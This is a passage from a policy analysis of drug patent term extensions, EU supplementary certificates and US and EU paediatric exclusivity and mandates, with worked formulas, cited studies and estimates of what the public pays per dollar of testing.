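Section 156 of the patent statute (govinfo, *Title 35—Patents*) allows extensions for patents on medicines for people and animals, medical devices, and food and colour additives. Morten (2026) points out in *The Second Patent Bargain* that makers of pesticides and commercial aircraft also lose patent time to required testing but get no extension. Congress has evidently not assumed that the public must always compensate for lost selling time.

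The product must have gone through regulatory review before sale, and in most cases the approval must be the first for its active ingredient. A firm therefore can't earn an extension by putting an approved drug into a new tablet, and a salt or ester of an approved ingredient counts as the same ingredient. The patent must still be in force and must not have been extended before. If it is about to expire during the review, the owner can ask for interim extensions of up to a year each.

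Each approval can extend only one patent. A drug often has several, covering the ingredient, the formulation or a method of use, and the firm chooses which one to extend. During the added time, a patent on a product covers only the product's approved uses.

The patent owner has 60 days from approval to apply for an extension. The FDA then checks the dates of the trials and the review, and the patent office calculates the extension. The process takes about three years on average, but the original patent usually has longer than that left.

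### Calculating the extension

The law divides the time before approval into two phases. The testing phase starts when the FDA allows trials in people and ends when the firm submits its application. The approval phase runs from that submission until the FDA approves the drug. Time spent on laboratory and animal studies adds nothing to the extension, which is one reason longer research still leaves a drug with less protection, according to Lietzan's article *The Drug Innovation Paradox*. Time spent on trials and review before the patent office issued the patent adds nothing either.

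Let *T* be the years of testing after the patent issued, *R* the years of review after it issued, and *L* the years left on the patent at approval. Any time when the firm failed to act with due diligence comes off *T* or *R* first. The rule is then:

extension = the smallest of *T*/2 + *R*, 5 years, and 14 − *L*

Under patent term extension, a firm gets credit for half of its testing time and all of the review time, up to five years. The extended patent cannot run more than 14 years past approval, so a patent that already has 14 years left at approval gets no extension.

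The hypothetical drug with a patent filed in January 2000 and approval in January 2012 shows how this works. Suppose the patent issued in 2003, trials in people began in July 2004, and the firm applied for approval in July 2010. The trials took six years and the review took 18 months, both close to the real averages. Half the trial time plus all of the review time is 4.5 years, which is under the five-year cap. The patent had eight years left at approval, so adding 4.5 years brings the remaining term to 12.5 years, which is under the 14-year limit. The firm gets the full 4.5 years, and the patent expires in July 2024 instead of January 2020.

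If the FDA found that the firm had left its trials idle for one of the six years, *T* would fall to five and the extension to four years. The firm would lose six months of protection for the idle year, on top of the sales it had already lost by launching late.

### What one more month of trials earns

The compensation rate follows from the formula, though the law does not state it. If the example drug's trials last *t* years and its other dates stay fixed, the FDA approves it in January of the year 2006 + *t*, with 14 − *t* years left on the patent. The credit for testing and review is then *t*/2 + 1.5 years.

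A firm whose trials last between three and seven years gets the full credit of *t*/2 + 1.5 years, where *t* is the length of the trials in years. If the trials are shorter, the 14-year limit applies because (14 − *t*) + (*t*/2 + 1.5) is more than 14. If they are longer, the five-year cap applies because *t*/2 + 1.5 is more than five.

| Length of trials | Approval | Patent left at approval | Extension | Protected life after approval | Protection added by one more month of trials |
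|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | January 2008 | 12 years | 2 years | 14 years | 1 month |
| 6 years | January 2012 | 8 years | 4.5 years | 12.5 years | Half a month |
| 9 years | January 2015 | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | None |

If a drug's trials last six years, another month of testing delays its launch by a month and extends its patent by half a month. The compensation rate is therefore one half, and the drug loses half a month of protected sales.

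If trials take nine years, the firm has used up its five years of extension. Longer trials would not move the patent's end date beyond January 2025, so the compensation rate is zero and each extra month of trials means one less month of protected sales.

When trials take two years, the patent ends exactly 14 years after approval. A month's delay in approval makes the patent expire a month later, so the compensation rate is one. In this range the law compensates for every kind of delay, including time in the laboratory, because the expiry date depends only on the approval date.

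Even at a rate of one, the firm loses money. By the formula for the repaid share, a firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year recovers about 25 percent of the value of a lost month when trials take two years, 14 percent when they take six, and nothing when they take nine. No firm would therefore prolong its trials to get a longer patent. The extension somewhat reduces the cost of extra testing for drugs with short or average trials, but not for drugs with the longest trials.

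A firm with a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease might already have spent eight years in trials. Another year of follow-up might show whether the benefit lasts or whether a rare harm appears. The firm would bear the whole cost of that year, while a firm with a two-year trial would get some of its cost back. Budish and colleagues argued instead for giving more protection to the products that take longest to test. The cap on extensions makes more sense as a way to limit how long patients and insurers pay high prices.

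Crediting testing and review at different rates is easier to defend. A firm controls the pace of its trials, so crediting only half of that time leaves it with a reason to hurry. It has much less control over how long the FDA takes. A law for AI models could likewise give less credit for a developer's own evaluations than for the weeks a model waits in an agency's queue. But a drug firm on the middle rate gains half a month of protection for each month it moves from the testing phase to the approval phase, so it has some reason to apply early and finish its studies during the review. Morten notes that some testing usually continues after the firm applies.

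### The European certificate

European countries make up for lost patent time with a separate right called a supplementary protection certificate, which takes effect when the patent expires. Under the EU's Regulation 469/2009, the certificate lasts for the time between the patent filing and the drug's first marketing approval in the European Economic Area, minus five years, up to a maximum of five years. Time spent on laboratory work, trials and review counts equally, with no deduction for a firm's delays.

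If Europe had also approved the example drug in January 2012, 12 years after the filing, the subtraction would give an extension of seven years, which the maximum would reduce to five. Protection would last until January 2025, six months longer than in the United States.

The European firm, however, would get no extra protection for another month of trials. When approval comes between five and ten years after filing, the certificate extends protection to 15 years after approval, so the compensation rate is one. After ten years, the certificate has reached its five-year maximum and the rate is zero. Morten puts the average time from filing to US approval at about 12 or 13 years. A drug that took as long in Europe would receive the full five years, however much longer the firm tested it.

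### What firms have received

The US patent office had granted 1,077 extensions by December 2025, according to Morten, and more than 90 percent of all extensions are for drugs. A study by Victor Van de Wiele and colleagues, which Morten cites, found that 319 of the 698 new drugs approved between 2000 and 2018, or about 45 percent, had received an extension. Lietzan and two co-authors estimated that at least 75 percent of eligible drug approvals led to a request. The first figure is lower partly because it includes drugs that had no patent to extend, and it may also miss some late approvals whose applications were still pending.

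Lietzan and the economist Kristina Acri carried out the most detailed study of how much time the rule gives back. They collected the patent and trial dates of 642 approved drugs with extended patents, going back to 1984. Shaffer, in *Professors Erika Lietzan and Kristina Acri on "Distorted Drug Patents"*, reports that trials took 6.04 years on average. At approval the patents had an average of 8.71 years left, and the extension added 2.87, for a total of about 11.6 years.

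Before its limits apply, the formula gives about 4.5 years, which is half of 6.04 years plus the 1.5 years that Lietzan and Acri found for an average review. Firms received well under that. The five-year cap and the 14-year limit explain part of the gap, as do trials that began before the patent issued. Congress also set a stricter cap of two years for products that were already patented and in testing when the law passed.

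Even with the extension, longer trials led to shorter protection. Karst (2019), in *Distorted Drug Patents*, describes the effect as small but strongly statistically significant. Drugs that hit the five-year cap were also less likely to come close to 14 years of protection. The type of disease a drug treats generally made no difference.

The formula alone suggests a larger effect, since each month of trials removes half a month of protection in the middle range and a full month above the cap. One likely reason is that firms choose which patent to extend. A firm whose trials ran long could pick a patent it had filed later, which would also expire later. The study also covers only drugs that reached the market, so it omits any project that a firm gave up because of long trials. The small effect on approved drugs therefore does not contradict the evidence from cancer research that long trials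 put firms off.

A change in patent law has made it harder for firms to choose a patent that expires later as the one to extend. Firms often file follow-up applications based on an earlier one, and the resulting patents are called child patents. When a patent's term ran from the day it issued, a child patent usually expired after its parent, and Congress let firms extend it. Since the mid-1990s, the term of new patents has run from the filing of the original application, so a child patent normally expires when its parent does. It also issues later than its parent, so less of the testing time counts towards an extension.

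Lietzan and Acri say that the effect is the opposite of what lawmakers intended in 1984. Readers who commented on a summary by Crouch (2019) objected that Congress changed the patent term on purpose in 1994, to stop applicants from gaining years through strings of related filings. Both views can be true, because Congress was solving a problem with patents in general and seems not to have considered how the change would affect extensions.

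A firm may now have to extend a later patent to get close to 14 years, and that patent generally covers something other than the active ingredient. Lietzan and Acri see this as a reason to be less suspicious of later patents on drugs. But such a patent may be worth less, because a rival can sometimes make a version of the drug that doesn't infringe it.

The extended patent does not always determine when generics arrive. Morris and Kresh (2024), in *Pharmaceutical "Nominal Patent Life" Versus "Effective Patent Life," Revisited*, looked at when generics actually arrived for more than 100 of the best-selling drugs of 2012 and found an average effective patent life of 13.35 years. This is nearly two years more than Lietzan and Acri's average and close to the 14 years in the statute. The samples differ, and firms have more reason to defend a best-seller with every patent they own.

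### How often the checks bite

The deduction for lack of diligence is the only part of the formula that depends on how a firm behaved. The statute defines diligence as the "attention, continuous directed effort, and timeliness" reasonably expected of an applicant. After the FDA publishes its calculation of the testing and approval phases, outsiders have 180 days to file a petition arguing that the firm was too slow. The agency then has 90 days to decide.

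Morten cites a 2017 count by two lawyers, who found only four such petitions since the law began, only one of which the FDA had decided. Outsiders rarely know why a trial stalled, and the firm has to give only a brief description of its activities and their dates.

The caps make a challenge even less attractive. If the example drug had spent nine years in trials, its credit would be six years, which the cap would cut to five. A challenger would have to prove more than two years of idleness before the extension shrank at all. The deduction therefore has the least effect on firms with the longest trials, where wasted time is probably easiest to find.

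Refusals are more common, but they concern eligibility. Lietzan counted 122 drugs that had failed to get an extension by early 2019, and Morten says the patent office refused none of them for breaking its disclosure rules. Most court cases have been about whether the active ingredient was new. The patent office turned down a petition that Morten helped bring over a Gilead HIV drug.

Stricter enforcement of the diligence requirement would not make the tests better, because the requirement concerns how quickly a firm works. A firm that promptly runs a small trial with a poor comparison drug would still meet it.

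None of this research shows that patent term extension made trials more thorough. Lietzan and Acri measured how long protection lasted, and Morris and Kresh measured when generics arrived. Morten reviews the scholarship since the 1980s and lists the questions scholars have asked. These include whether extensions are long enough, whether they delay generics too much and whether they steer firms away from slow research, but not whether firms test more carefully.

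Researchers could study this by comparing trials by firms near the five-year cap, where extra testing adds no patent time, with trials by firms that still recover half of any added testing time. They could check which trials enrolled more patients or followed them for longer, but would have to account for slow diseases needing longer trials anyway. Comparing Europe with the United States would be less informative, since firms often use the same trials to apply in both places.

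### Making disclosure a condition

Morten complains that the public pays for the extension but learns nothing new from it. An inventor has to explain the invention to get the original patent, but does so years before anyone knows whether the drug works. By the time a firm asks for an extension, the FDA has detailed evidence of whether it works, but most of that evidence stays secret.

Morten's examples include the diabetes drug Ozempic, which spent 2,970 days in the testing phase. The patent office extended its patent by 1,040 days. Half the testing time alone is 1,485 days, so either the limits or the rule on testing before the patent issued must have reduced the extension. The firm's application lists its tests and the dates it sent data to the FDA, but not the results.

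The patent office also extended a patent on Exondys 51, a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy, by about three and a half years. Morten says the drug has never shown a measurable benefit in a successful trial. A journalist sued for the evidence behind the drug's approval but got only part of it.

The 1984 Act requires the FDA to release safety and effectiveness data on request once a generic could win approval, "unless extraordinary circumstances are shown". Opponents of disclosure, including Senator Orrin Hatch, built a record in Congress to support a broad reading of that exception, and the FDA has since used it to withhold data on nearly every drug. Morten attributes this mainly to the agency's reluctance to take on more work.

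Under Morten's proposal, the FDA would publish the firm's overview and summary of its clinical evidence on the day an extension takes effect, along with each trial's report, protocol and data analysis plan. Outsiders could use the protocol and plan to check whether the firm changed its methods or its measure of success partway through the trial. A firm that preferred secrecy could turn down the extension.

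Regulators in the European Union and Canada already publish these documents. Researchers have used them to find that Canada approved the painkiller OxyContin without properly assessing the risk of addiction, and to question whether the flu drug Tamiflu kept people out of hospital. Morten also cites a 2025 review by Jeffrey Aronson and Igho Onakpoya, which found that full trial reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than journal articles do.

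Drug firms have objected to this kind of disclosure since 1984, when executives from three firms warned that foreign competitors could use the data to win approval abroad. Morten answers that regulators in China and India do not rely on these summaries when they approve generics, and that the FDA could require users to promise not to submit them elsewhere, as Europe and Canada do. Morten knows of no company that has tried to exploit the European or Canadian releases, which is good evidence that the commercial risk is small.

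Legal scholars including Lietzan have argued that forced disclosure would take private property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Industry groups threatened to sue over narrower disclosure plans in 2010 and 2016. Morten expects such a lawsuit to fail, because firms could remove genuine trade secrets and the government would not have promised them secrecy. The firm would also be accepting a valuable benefit in exchange, which strengthens the government's case. Morten and Amy Kapczynski had earlier proposed releasing data on every approved drug. Morten tied the new plan to extensions partly because the threat of lawsuits can stop an agency from acting even when it would probably win.

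That compromise makes the plan less useful. It would leave out every drug without an extension, and the documents would usually appear two or three years after approval, when many patients had already taken the drug. Firms could also choose secrecy. A few more years without generics can be worth billions of dollars for a best-seller, so its maker would probably accept disclosure, but a firm with a less profitable drug and embarrassing trial results might not. Outsiders would have particular reason to want those results.

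The patent office could adopt the plan without Congress, since the law already lets it set disclosure requirements for extensions. But Morten thinks legislation is more realistic, because the two agencies are cautious about new transparency programmes and reluctant to work together. Either way, critics could examine trials while the drug was still earning money, which would give firms a reason, missing from the present formula, to care about the quality of their trials. It is uncertain how much difference this would make, because Morten's examples are of flaws that outsiders found after the trials ended, not of firms that designed better trials because they expected outsiders to look.

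## Paying for children's drug trials with six months of exclusivity

Patent term extension compensates firms for trials they had to run anyway. Since 1997 the United States has also used exclusivity to encourage trials that few firms were running. If the FDA asks a firm to test a drug in children and the firm does so, the firm gets six more months without generic competition. A second US law requires some of these trials but offers no reward, while the European Union requires them and rewards them with six months of protection. These programmes are the closest available evidence on whether exclusivity can get firms to do testing.

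Unlike the 1984 bargain, the six months of exclusivity reward the firm for running the trials rather than make up for a delay. Most of the drugs are already on sale to adults while the children's trials run, so the firm loses no selling time.

### From a written request to six more months

Doctors have long given children drugs that firms have tested only in adults. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) noted that only a quarter of drugs on the US market had historically had enough data to support instructions for use in children. In 1994 the FDA encouraged firms to collect more data, but it did not require new studies, and few firms ran any. In 1997 Congress began rewarding firms that ran them with six months of exclusivity.

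The U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs* section sets out the procedure. The FDA sends the firm a written request that describes the studies it wants, including their design and the number of patients, and sets a deadline. The firm has 180 days to agree, or to decline and give its reasons. Firms usually start the process by proposing studies themselves. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that 320 of the 394 written requests the FDA had issued by August 2010 followed such a proposal.

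Once the firm submits its results, the FDA has another 180 days to accept or reject them. The law lets the agency consider only whether the studies fairly respond to the request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules, not whether the drug worked. The FDA must decide at least nine months before the drug's protection ends, or the firm gets no extra exclusivity.

The six months are added to whatever protection the drug already has. If the hypothetical drug with a patent extended to July 2024 had earned the reward, generics would have had to wait until January 2025. Five years of data exclusivity become five and a half, and the seven years for a rare-disease drug become seven and a half. The extension keeps generics out of the whole market, including the adult market, which is usually much larger. People who buy the drug for adults therefore pay for the trials in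 children, and the amount depends on how well the drug sells.

### Paying for bad news

A firm earns the same six months of exclusivity whether its trial shows that a drug works in children or that it doesn't. If Congress had rewarded only trials that led to a new approved use, firms would have tested drugs in children only when they expected to succeed, and doctors would have gone on prescribing the rest without good evidence. The law also requires the FDA to put the result on the drug's label, whether it is good, bad or inconclusive.

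Between 2002 and 2004, firms submitted results for 59 drugs from 137 trials, which had enrolled nearly 23,000 children. Li and colleagues found problems with 20 of the drugs, about a third. Twelve proved ineffective in children, nine had new safety information and five needed a different dose, with some drugs in more than one group.

The most important case was antidepressants. FDA advisers recommended that the agency use its strongest type of warning to alert people that some of these drugs increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in young people. Most of the data came from trials that firms had run to earn exclusivity. Firms would have had much less reason to run them if they could earn exclusivity only if the trials succeeded.

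The same rule rewards inconclusive trials. One firm tested a drug for type 2 diabetes in 195 young patients. The new label said the data were insufficient to recommend using it in children, but Li and colleagues estimated that the firm still gained a net $134 million from the exclusivity.

### What firms spent and earned

Li and colleagues examined whether six months was too generous by comparing the cost of the trials with the profit from six more months of sales for nine drugs, each from a different area of medicine. They estimated the cost of the trials from the final study reports and industry databases. The median cost of the trials for one written request was $12.3 million. The median gain, after tax and trial costs, was $134 million.

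Five of the nine show how widely the results varied.

| Condition | Yearly US sales | Cost of trials | Net gain from six months | Net gain from three months | Result in children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $4.0 billion | $9.9 million | $508 million | $251 million | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | $2.7 billion | $49.6 million | $242 million | $104 million | No benefit shown; suicide warning |
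| Type 2 diabetes | $1.9 billion | $8.8 million | $134 million | $64 million | Too little data to recommend use |
| High blood pressure | $292 million | $14.8 million | $41 million | $15 million | New dosing information |
| Bacterial infection | $45 million | $18.9 million | Loss of $8.9 million | Loss of $11.1 million | Approved from three months of age |

The reward bears almost no relation to the cost of the trials. The antibiotic's maker lost money after spending nearly twice as much as the reflux drug's maker, which earned half a billion dollars. The reward also doesn't depend on how much children need the information.

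Congress was considering cutting the reward to three months, which would have reduced the median gain to $64 million. Li and colleagues warned that firms might then stop testing drugs with small profits, such as those for infections and high blood pressure. Their sample gives this warning little support, since all eight drugs that made money with six months would also have made money with three. But the sample overrepresents best-sellers. Five of its nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 percent of the 59 drugs that firms had submitted.

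A rough calculation shows what a more ordinary drug would earn. Li and colleagues generally assumed that a firm receives 90 percent of its listed sales after discounts and keeps half of that after the costs of making and selling the drug. Six months of sales are therefore worth 22.5 percent of a year's listed sales before tax (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the trials cost the median $12.3 million, the firm breaks even when the drug sells about $55 million a year, or about $110 million with a three-month reward. The median drug among the 59 sold $181 million a year, so its maker would have profited from either reward.

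This assumes, however, that generics would have taken every sale from their first day on the market. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024) assume in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* that generics take 55 percent of the market in the first six months. The break-even points then rise to about $100 million and $199 million, and the maker of the median drug would lose money on a three-month reward. Li and colleagues also left out some costs, such as developing a liquid version for small children. Their warning therefore looks right for ordinary drugs, but three months would have been plenty for a best-seller, so no single number of months could have suited both.

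Later studies found similar returns. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, describes a study by Sinha and colleagues of 54 drugs that earned the extra exclusivity between 2007 and 2012. The firms ran 141 trials with 20,240 children, which cost $4.9 billion in total. The median net return was $176 million, and the median ratio of net return to cost was 680 percent. Brennan gives a median cost of $36.4 million per trial, but this is more likely the cost per drug. The average drug had between two and three trials, so at $36.4 million each, a 680 percent return would have been over $600 million, not $176 million.

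Thirty-one of the 54 drugs had at least one trial showing that they were safe and effective in children. The FDA approved 29 for a wider range of ages and three for a new use.

Sarpatwari and colleagues studied four cancer drugs. The trials cost an average of $39 million per drug, and the six months of exclusivity brought in an average of $309 million in revenue, though the profit was lower. Revenue ranged from $42 million for eribulin, which may not have covered the costs, to $741 million for ruxolitinib. Only one of the four drugs, dasatinib, won approval for use in children. The Children's Oncology Group, a research network with public support, ran nine of the 12 trials under contract to the manufacturers.

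### Why the reward encourages firms to wait

The six extra months begin when the drug's other protection ends, however early the firm finishes its trials. A firm that starts sooner pays for the trials sooner but gets the same reward on the same date. At a discount rate of 10 percent, delaying a $39 million trial programme by five years saves the firm about $15 million in present value. If the drug earns little from children, the firm profits most by finishing just before the nine-month cut-off.

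All four cancer drugs earned the reward between 11 and 13 years after the FDA first approved them for adults. Trials in childhood cancer are slow because there are few patients, so strategy may not explain all of the delay. In Li and colleagues' sample, three of the nine drugs had less than a year of protection left when their makers sent the trial results to the FDA, but another had more than seven years, so some firms evidently did not wait until protection was about to end. Still, the programme gives firms no financial reason to hurry, and doctors go without the results until the trials are done.

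### A legal duty without fines

A firm could turn down the reward and leave its drug untested in children. In December 1998 the FDA issued a rule requiring studies in children for some drugs. A federal court struck down the rule in 2002, and Congress replaced it the next year with the Pediatric Research Equity Act (Karst 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). The Act applies when a firm seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug. It generally exempts uses for rare diseases. The FDA often lets the firm start selling the drug to adults before completing the studies in children.

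Firms have often missed the deadlines. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed the drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 required studies due by the end of 2024, firms had completed 55 percent, including 24 percent by the original deadline. Ten years after approval, firms had finished about 60 percent of the studies, though 92 percent were due. The FDA had extended more than half of the deadlines, by an average of 2.9 years.

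An earlier study led by Thomas Hwang, covering approvals from 2007 to 2014, found that firms had completed 33.8 percent of required studies after a median of 6.8 years, according to HealthDay News (2018). They had completed 56 percent of studies of how children's bodies absorb and process a drug, but only 29 percent of studies of whether it works, which would tell doctors most about whether to prescribe it. McGonigle and colleagues found the same pattern, with rates of 71 and 47 percent.

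A trial can run late even when the company acts in good faith. Some of the diseases are rare in children, and parents who can already get a drug from their doctor may see no reason to enroll their child in a trial where the child might get a placebo. McGonigle and colleagues had too little public information to say why individual studies ran late.

The FDA had few ways to speed up the required studies. It could publish a letter saying that a firm had not complied, but only after the firm had missed the final deadline. It could also ask a court to stop sales or seize the drug, but that was an extreme response to a late study of a medicine that adults need. The law barred it from imposing fines or withdrawing the drug's approval. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) found that 65 of 137 required studies had fallen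 behind and that the FDA had sent letters about nine. Firms then completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of four years after the letter.

On February 3, 2026, Congress strengthened the law so that a firm can face fines and criminal penalties if it has shown a lack of due diligence. The FDA must first send the firm a letter, allow 45 days for an answer and review the response. The agency still can't withdraw the drug's approval, and the new penalties don't apply to a drug that is no longer on sale.

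There is no record yet of how well this works. The House version of the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* allowed penalties only for failures at least 180 days after enactment. If the final law kept that rule, the first cases could not have arisen before August. Proving a lack of diligence may be hard, since outsiders have almost never managed it against firms seeking patent term extensions, but the FDA at least has the firm's own progress reports.

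The fines may also face a constitutional challenge. In August 2026 the Justice Department decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review a ruling, based on the right to a jury trial, against FDA fines on an e-cigarette seller. Dickos and Ellison (2026) write in *The CMP Plot Thickens* that this raises questions about the agency's power to impose fines outside tobacco too. A week after that decision, the department suggested in another case that it would continue to defend the tobacco fines, so the position is unsettled.

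Karst describes another way a firm might avoid the duty to test in children. Generics are exempt, so the firm could seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, ask the FDA to withdraw the original approval, and then sell the copy under the brand name. Karst knows of no firm that has done this. The FDA told Karst that it would probably accept such an application for review, but that approval would raise a policy question it had not settled.

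Karst also argues that the mandate can destroy a good drug, because children's studies can cost more than a drug with modest sales will ever earn. This is a fair objection to the mandate, but six months of exclusivity would do little to answer it, because the drugs at risk, like the antibiotic in Li and colleagues' study, sell too little for six more months to be worth much.

### Requiring the trials and rewarding them

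The European Union adopted both methods in 2007. Before a firm applies to sell a new medicine, it must agree with the European Medicines Agency on a plan for studies in children, unless the agency grants a waiver. If the firm breaks the agreement, regulators can block its application for adults. Once it has completed every study in the plan, it can receive six more months on its supplementary protection certificate. For a rare-disease medicine, the reward is instead two more years of the market exclusivity granted by the EU's separate law on such medicines. The European Commission's *Joint evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 of the European Parliament* (2020) covers both laws.

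*Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* (Hwang, Tomasi and Bourgeois, 2018) followed the 326 children's trials that the EU required for 122 medicines authorised from 2010 to 2014. By November 2017, firms had completed 38 percent of the trials. To earn the reward, a firm must complete every trial in a medicine's plan, and firms had done this for only 21 of the medicines.

The deadline made a large difference. Firms completed 86 percent of the trials that the plan required them to finish before the medicine went on sale, but only 23 percent of those it allowed them to finish afterwards. The same six months of exclusivity were on offer in both cases, but firms risked delaying their sales to adults only in the first.

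Some of that gap has other causes. Trials with later deadlines had less time to finish before the study ended, and regulators probably allowed more time for harder trials. Hwang and colleagues still found a large difference after adjusting for the type of study and disease, though they could not adjust for everything that might make a trial difficult. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that firms respond much more to a threat to their launch date than to a reward many years away.

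Three-quarters of the trials had the later kind of deadline. The law allows this because making adults wait years for a useful medicine while a firm recruits enough children to test would also do harm. But by allowing it, regulators gave up their strongest means of pressure in most cases.

### Three records that are hard to compare

It would be convenient to line up the three programmes and pick the one with the highest completion rate.

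| Programme | Must the firm test? | What it earns | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusivity programme | No | Six months | 394 requests and 173 drugs with the reward by August 2010 |
| US Pediatric Research Equity Act | Yes, but with no fines before 2026 | Nothing under the Act itself | 55 percent of studies due by the end of 2024 completed |
| EU Paediatric Regulation | Yes, and approval for adults can depend on it | Six months, once every study is complete | 38 percent of trials completed by November 2017 |

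Studies of the reward mostly start with drugs that earned it, so they leave out firms that didn't finish their trials, whereas studies of the mandates start with every trial a regulator required. Counting the FDA's written requests for trials gives a fairer measure of the US reward. By August 2010 the FDA had issued 394 requests and granted exclusivity for 173 drugs, or 44 for every 100 requests. Some trials were still running, so the final share would have been higher, but this evidence doesn't show that firms finish rewarded trials much more often than required ones.

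Selection also makes the reward look more effective than it is. Firms proposed most of the studies, and they had a strong incentive to propose those that would cost little compared with the drug's sales. A mandate also covers drugs that sell poorly and trials that are difficult to run. Many firms would decline the reward for those trials if a regulator offered it.

The two American programmes also overlap. A written request can include studies that the mandate already requires, so a firm can earn six months of exclusivity for trials it had to run anyway. Of the 273 children's studies that firms completed between September 2007 and June 2010, 151 fell under the mandate alone, 51 under the reward alone and 71 under both. For those 71, the reward may have made firms finish sooner or may have had no effect. The programme's early success cannot be credited to the reward alone, because the FDA's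 first mandatory rule existed from 1998 to 2002.

The mandate has led to more new information on labels than the reward has, partly because it covers many more products. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that 768 products gained information about children between 2002 and 2019, 63 percent of them under the mandate, 21 percent under the reward and 16 percent under both. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) warns that the FDA's lists of these changes are incomplete for earlier years. The totals are also a poor measure of the testing's value, because a change can be anything from a slightly wider age range to the discovery that a drug is dangerous.

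Comparing the European and American mandates is the most direct test of what a reward adds to a legal requirement. European firms had completed 38 percent of required trials after a median of 7.6 years, and American firms 33.8 percent after 6.8 years. The European count starts earlier, when the agency publishes the plan, and the medicines differed. Even so, such similar results are hard to reconcile with the idea that six months of exclusivity makes firms finish legally required trials much faster.

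The case for the reward is stronger where no mandate applies. Li and colleagues point out that the FDA had little power to demand studies of drugs already on the market, and firms had largely ignored its 1994 appeal for such studies. In the first decade of the reward, firms ran more than 300 studies, and over 115 products gained new labels. Even allowing for the mandatory rule, money seems very likely to have changed what firms did.

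### How good the trials were and who saw the results

A finished trial can still be a poor one. Under the US reward, a trial's quality depends mainly on what the FDA asks for in its request, because a firm earns no extra exclusivity for enrolling more children or following them for longer than the FDA asked. The FDA can set higher requirements at the start, but if it asks for too much, the firm can decline.

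European firms often asked to change their plans after regulators had agreed to them. Hwang and colleagues found that firms changed the number of patients in 83 of the 326 trials and reduced it in 60 of those, by a median of 29 percent. Firms also changed what 69 trials would measure. Such changes can be sensible when patients are hard to find or new evidence makes the old plan unethical, but they can also weaken a trial, and a count of completed trials does not show which trials were weakened.

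Nobody appears to have compared the quality of rewarded and required trials. McGonigle and colleagues could not judge how rigorous the required studies were, because the FDA publishes too little about their design. Love, Ress and Cassedy (2023), in *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost*, complain that the FDA does not report how many patients firms enrolled in the studies it requested. The evidence therefore shows that exclusivity can lead to more trials, but not whether firms test more carefully when they expect a reward.

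Many results never appeared in medical journals. Of the 124 completed European trials, 85 percent had results in a public registry or a journal, but only 60 percent had a journal article. Of all the trials the EU had required, including unfinished ones, 23 percent had reached a journal. A doctor who relied on journals would have missed any safety problems that came up in trials without a journal article. Publication has also been slow in the United States, especially for trials under the mandate, according to a report by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

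The American reward has a safeguard against this. The FDA must publish its medical and statistical reviews within 210 days of receiving the studies, and the findings go on the label, so a firm can't collect its six months and keep a bad result secret. Patent term extension requires less disclosure, though Morten proposes adding a similar requirement to it.

The mandate also requires firms to add results to the label, but bad results have taken longer to appear there. McGonigle and colleagues found that new approvals for children reached the label an average of 5.7 years after the drug went on sale, while statements that a drug was unsafe or ineffective took 8.3 years, leaving doctors without a warning in the meantime. Only seven drugs had such statements, so the gap may not be typical.

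Even a label that is updated promptly helps only if doctors act on it. *New Clinical Information and Physician Prescribing* notes that there is little evidence on whether the new labels have changed what doctors prescribe to children.

### What the public paid for each dollar of testing

Firms spent a total of $127 million after tax on trials of the nine drugs Li and colleagues studied, and took in about $1.6 billion from the six months of exclusivity, or almost $13 for each dollar spent. The reflux drug accounted for nearly a third of that income. Three months of exclusivity would have brought in a little over $6 per dollar. Sinha and colleagues' median return implies nearly $8 per dollar, and the four cancer drugs brought in about $8 of revenue per dollar.

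These figures show what firms received. Purchasers lost less, because without the exclusivity they would still have paid for generics. For the four cancer drugs, the six months moved $1.24 billion of sales from generics to the brands. If the generics would have been 40 percent cheaper, the discount in Hemphill and Sampat's example, purchasers overpaid by about $495 million. The trials cost $156 million, so the public paid roughly $3.20 for each dollar of testing. At an 80 percent discount, the public paid roughly $6.30. Both figures probably understate the cost, because a six-month delay also postpones the further price cuts that come as more generic makers enter.

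Some of that money may have been well spent. A warning that keeps children off a harmful drug, or a correct dose for a common one, could be worth far more than any of these sums, and Li and colleagues did not try to estimate that value. But the public could have had the same information for less money. Sinha and colleagues suggest a fixed payment for each completed study, or direct public funding.

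The FDA could also have asked for more in return. A firm that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from six more months would probably agree to a much larger trial than one that expects to break even. Love and colleagues, who campaign for lower drug prices, compared the FDA's requests with public spending on each drug in 2021. Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public health programmes, spent about $1.7 billion on the asthma drug Breo Ellipta and about $2 billion on the bladder drug Myrbetriq. The FDA asked for at least 850 patients in the Breo Ellipta trials and about 50 in the Myrbetriq trials, though the reward for each set was the same six months. Children with bladder conditions may be harder to recruit than children with asthma, which would justify some of the difference.

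## How firms prolong exclusivity and who pays

A modest statutory extension can cost the public far more than expected if firms find ways to prolong it. Critics of the drug industry say firms have done this since 1984 by obtaining later patents or making minor changes to a product, a practice they call evergreening. Firms prefer the term life-cycle management, and the two sides also disagree about how much extra protection firms get.

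### Later patents on the same drug

A drug's primary patent covers its active ingredient. The firm can also file secondary patents on, for example, a formulation, a chemical variant or a way of using the drug. Patents filed later tend to expire later, and Hemphill and Sampat found that firms file primary patents an average of 12 years before FDA approval and secondary patents an average of seven years before. For one drug in ten, the firm files at least one patent after approval.

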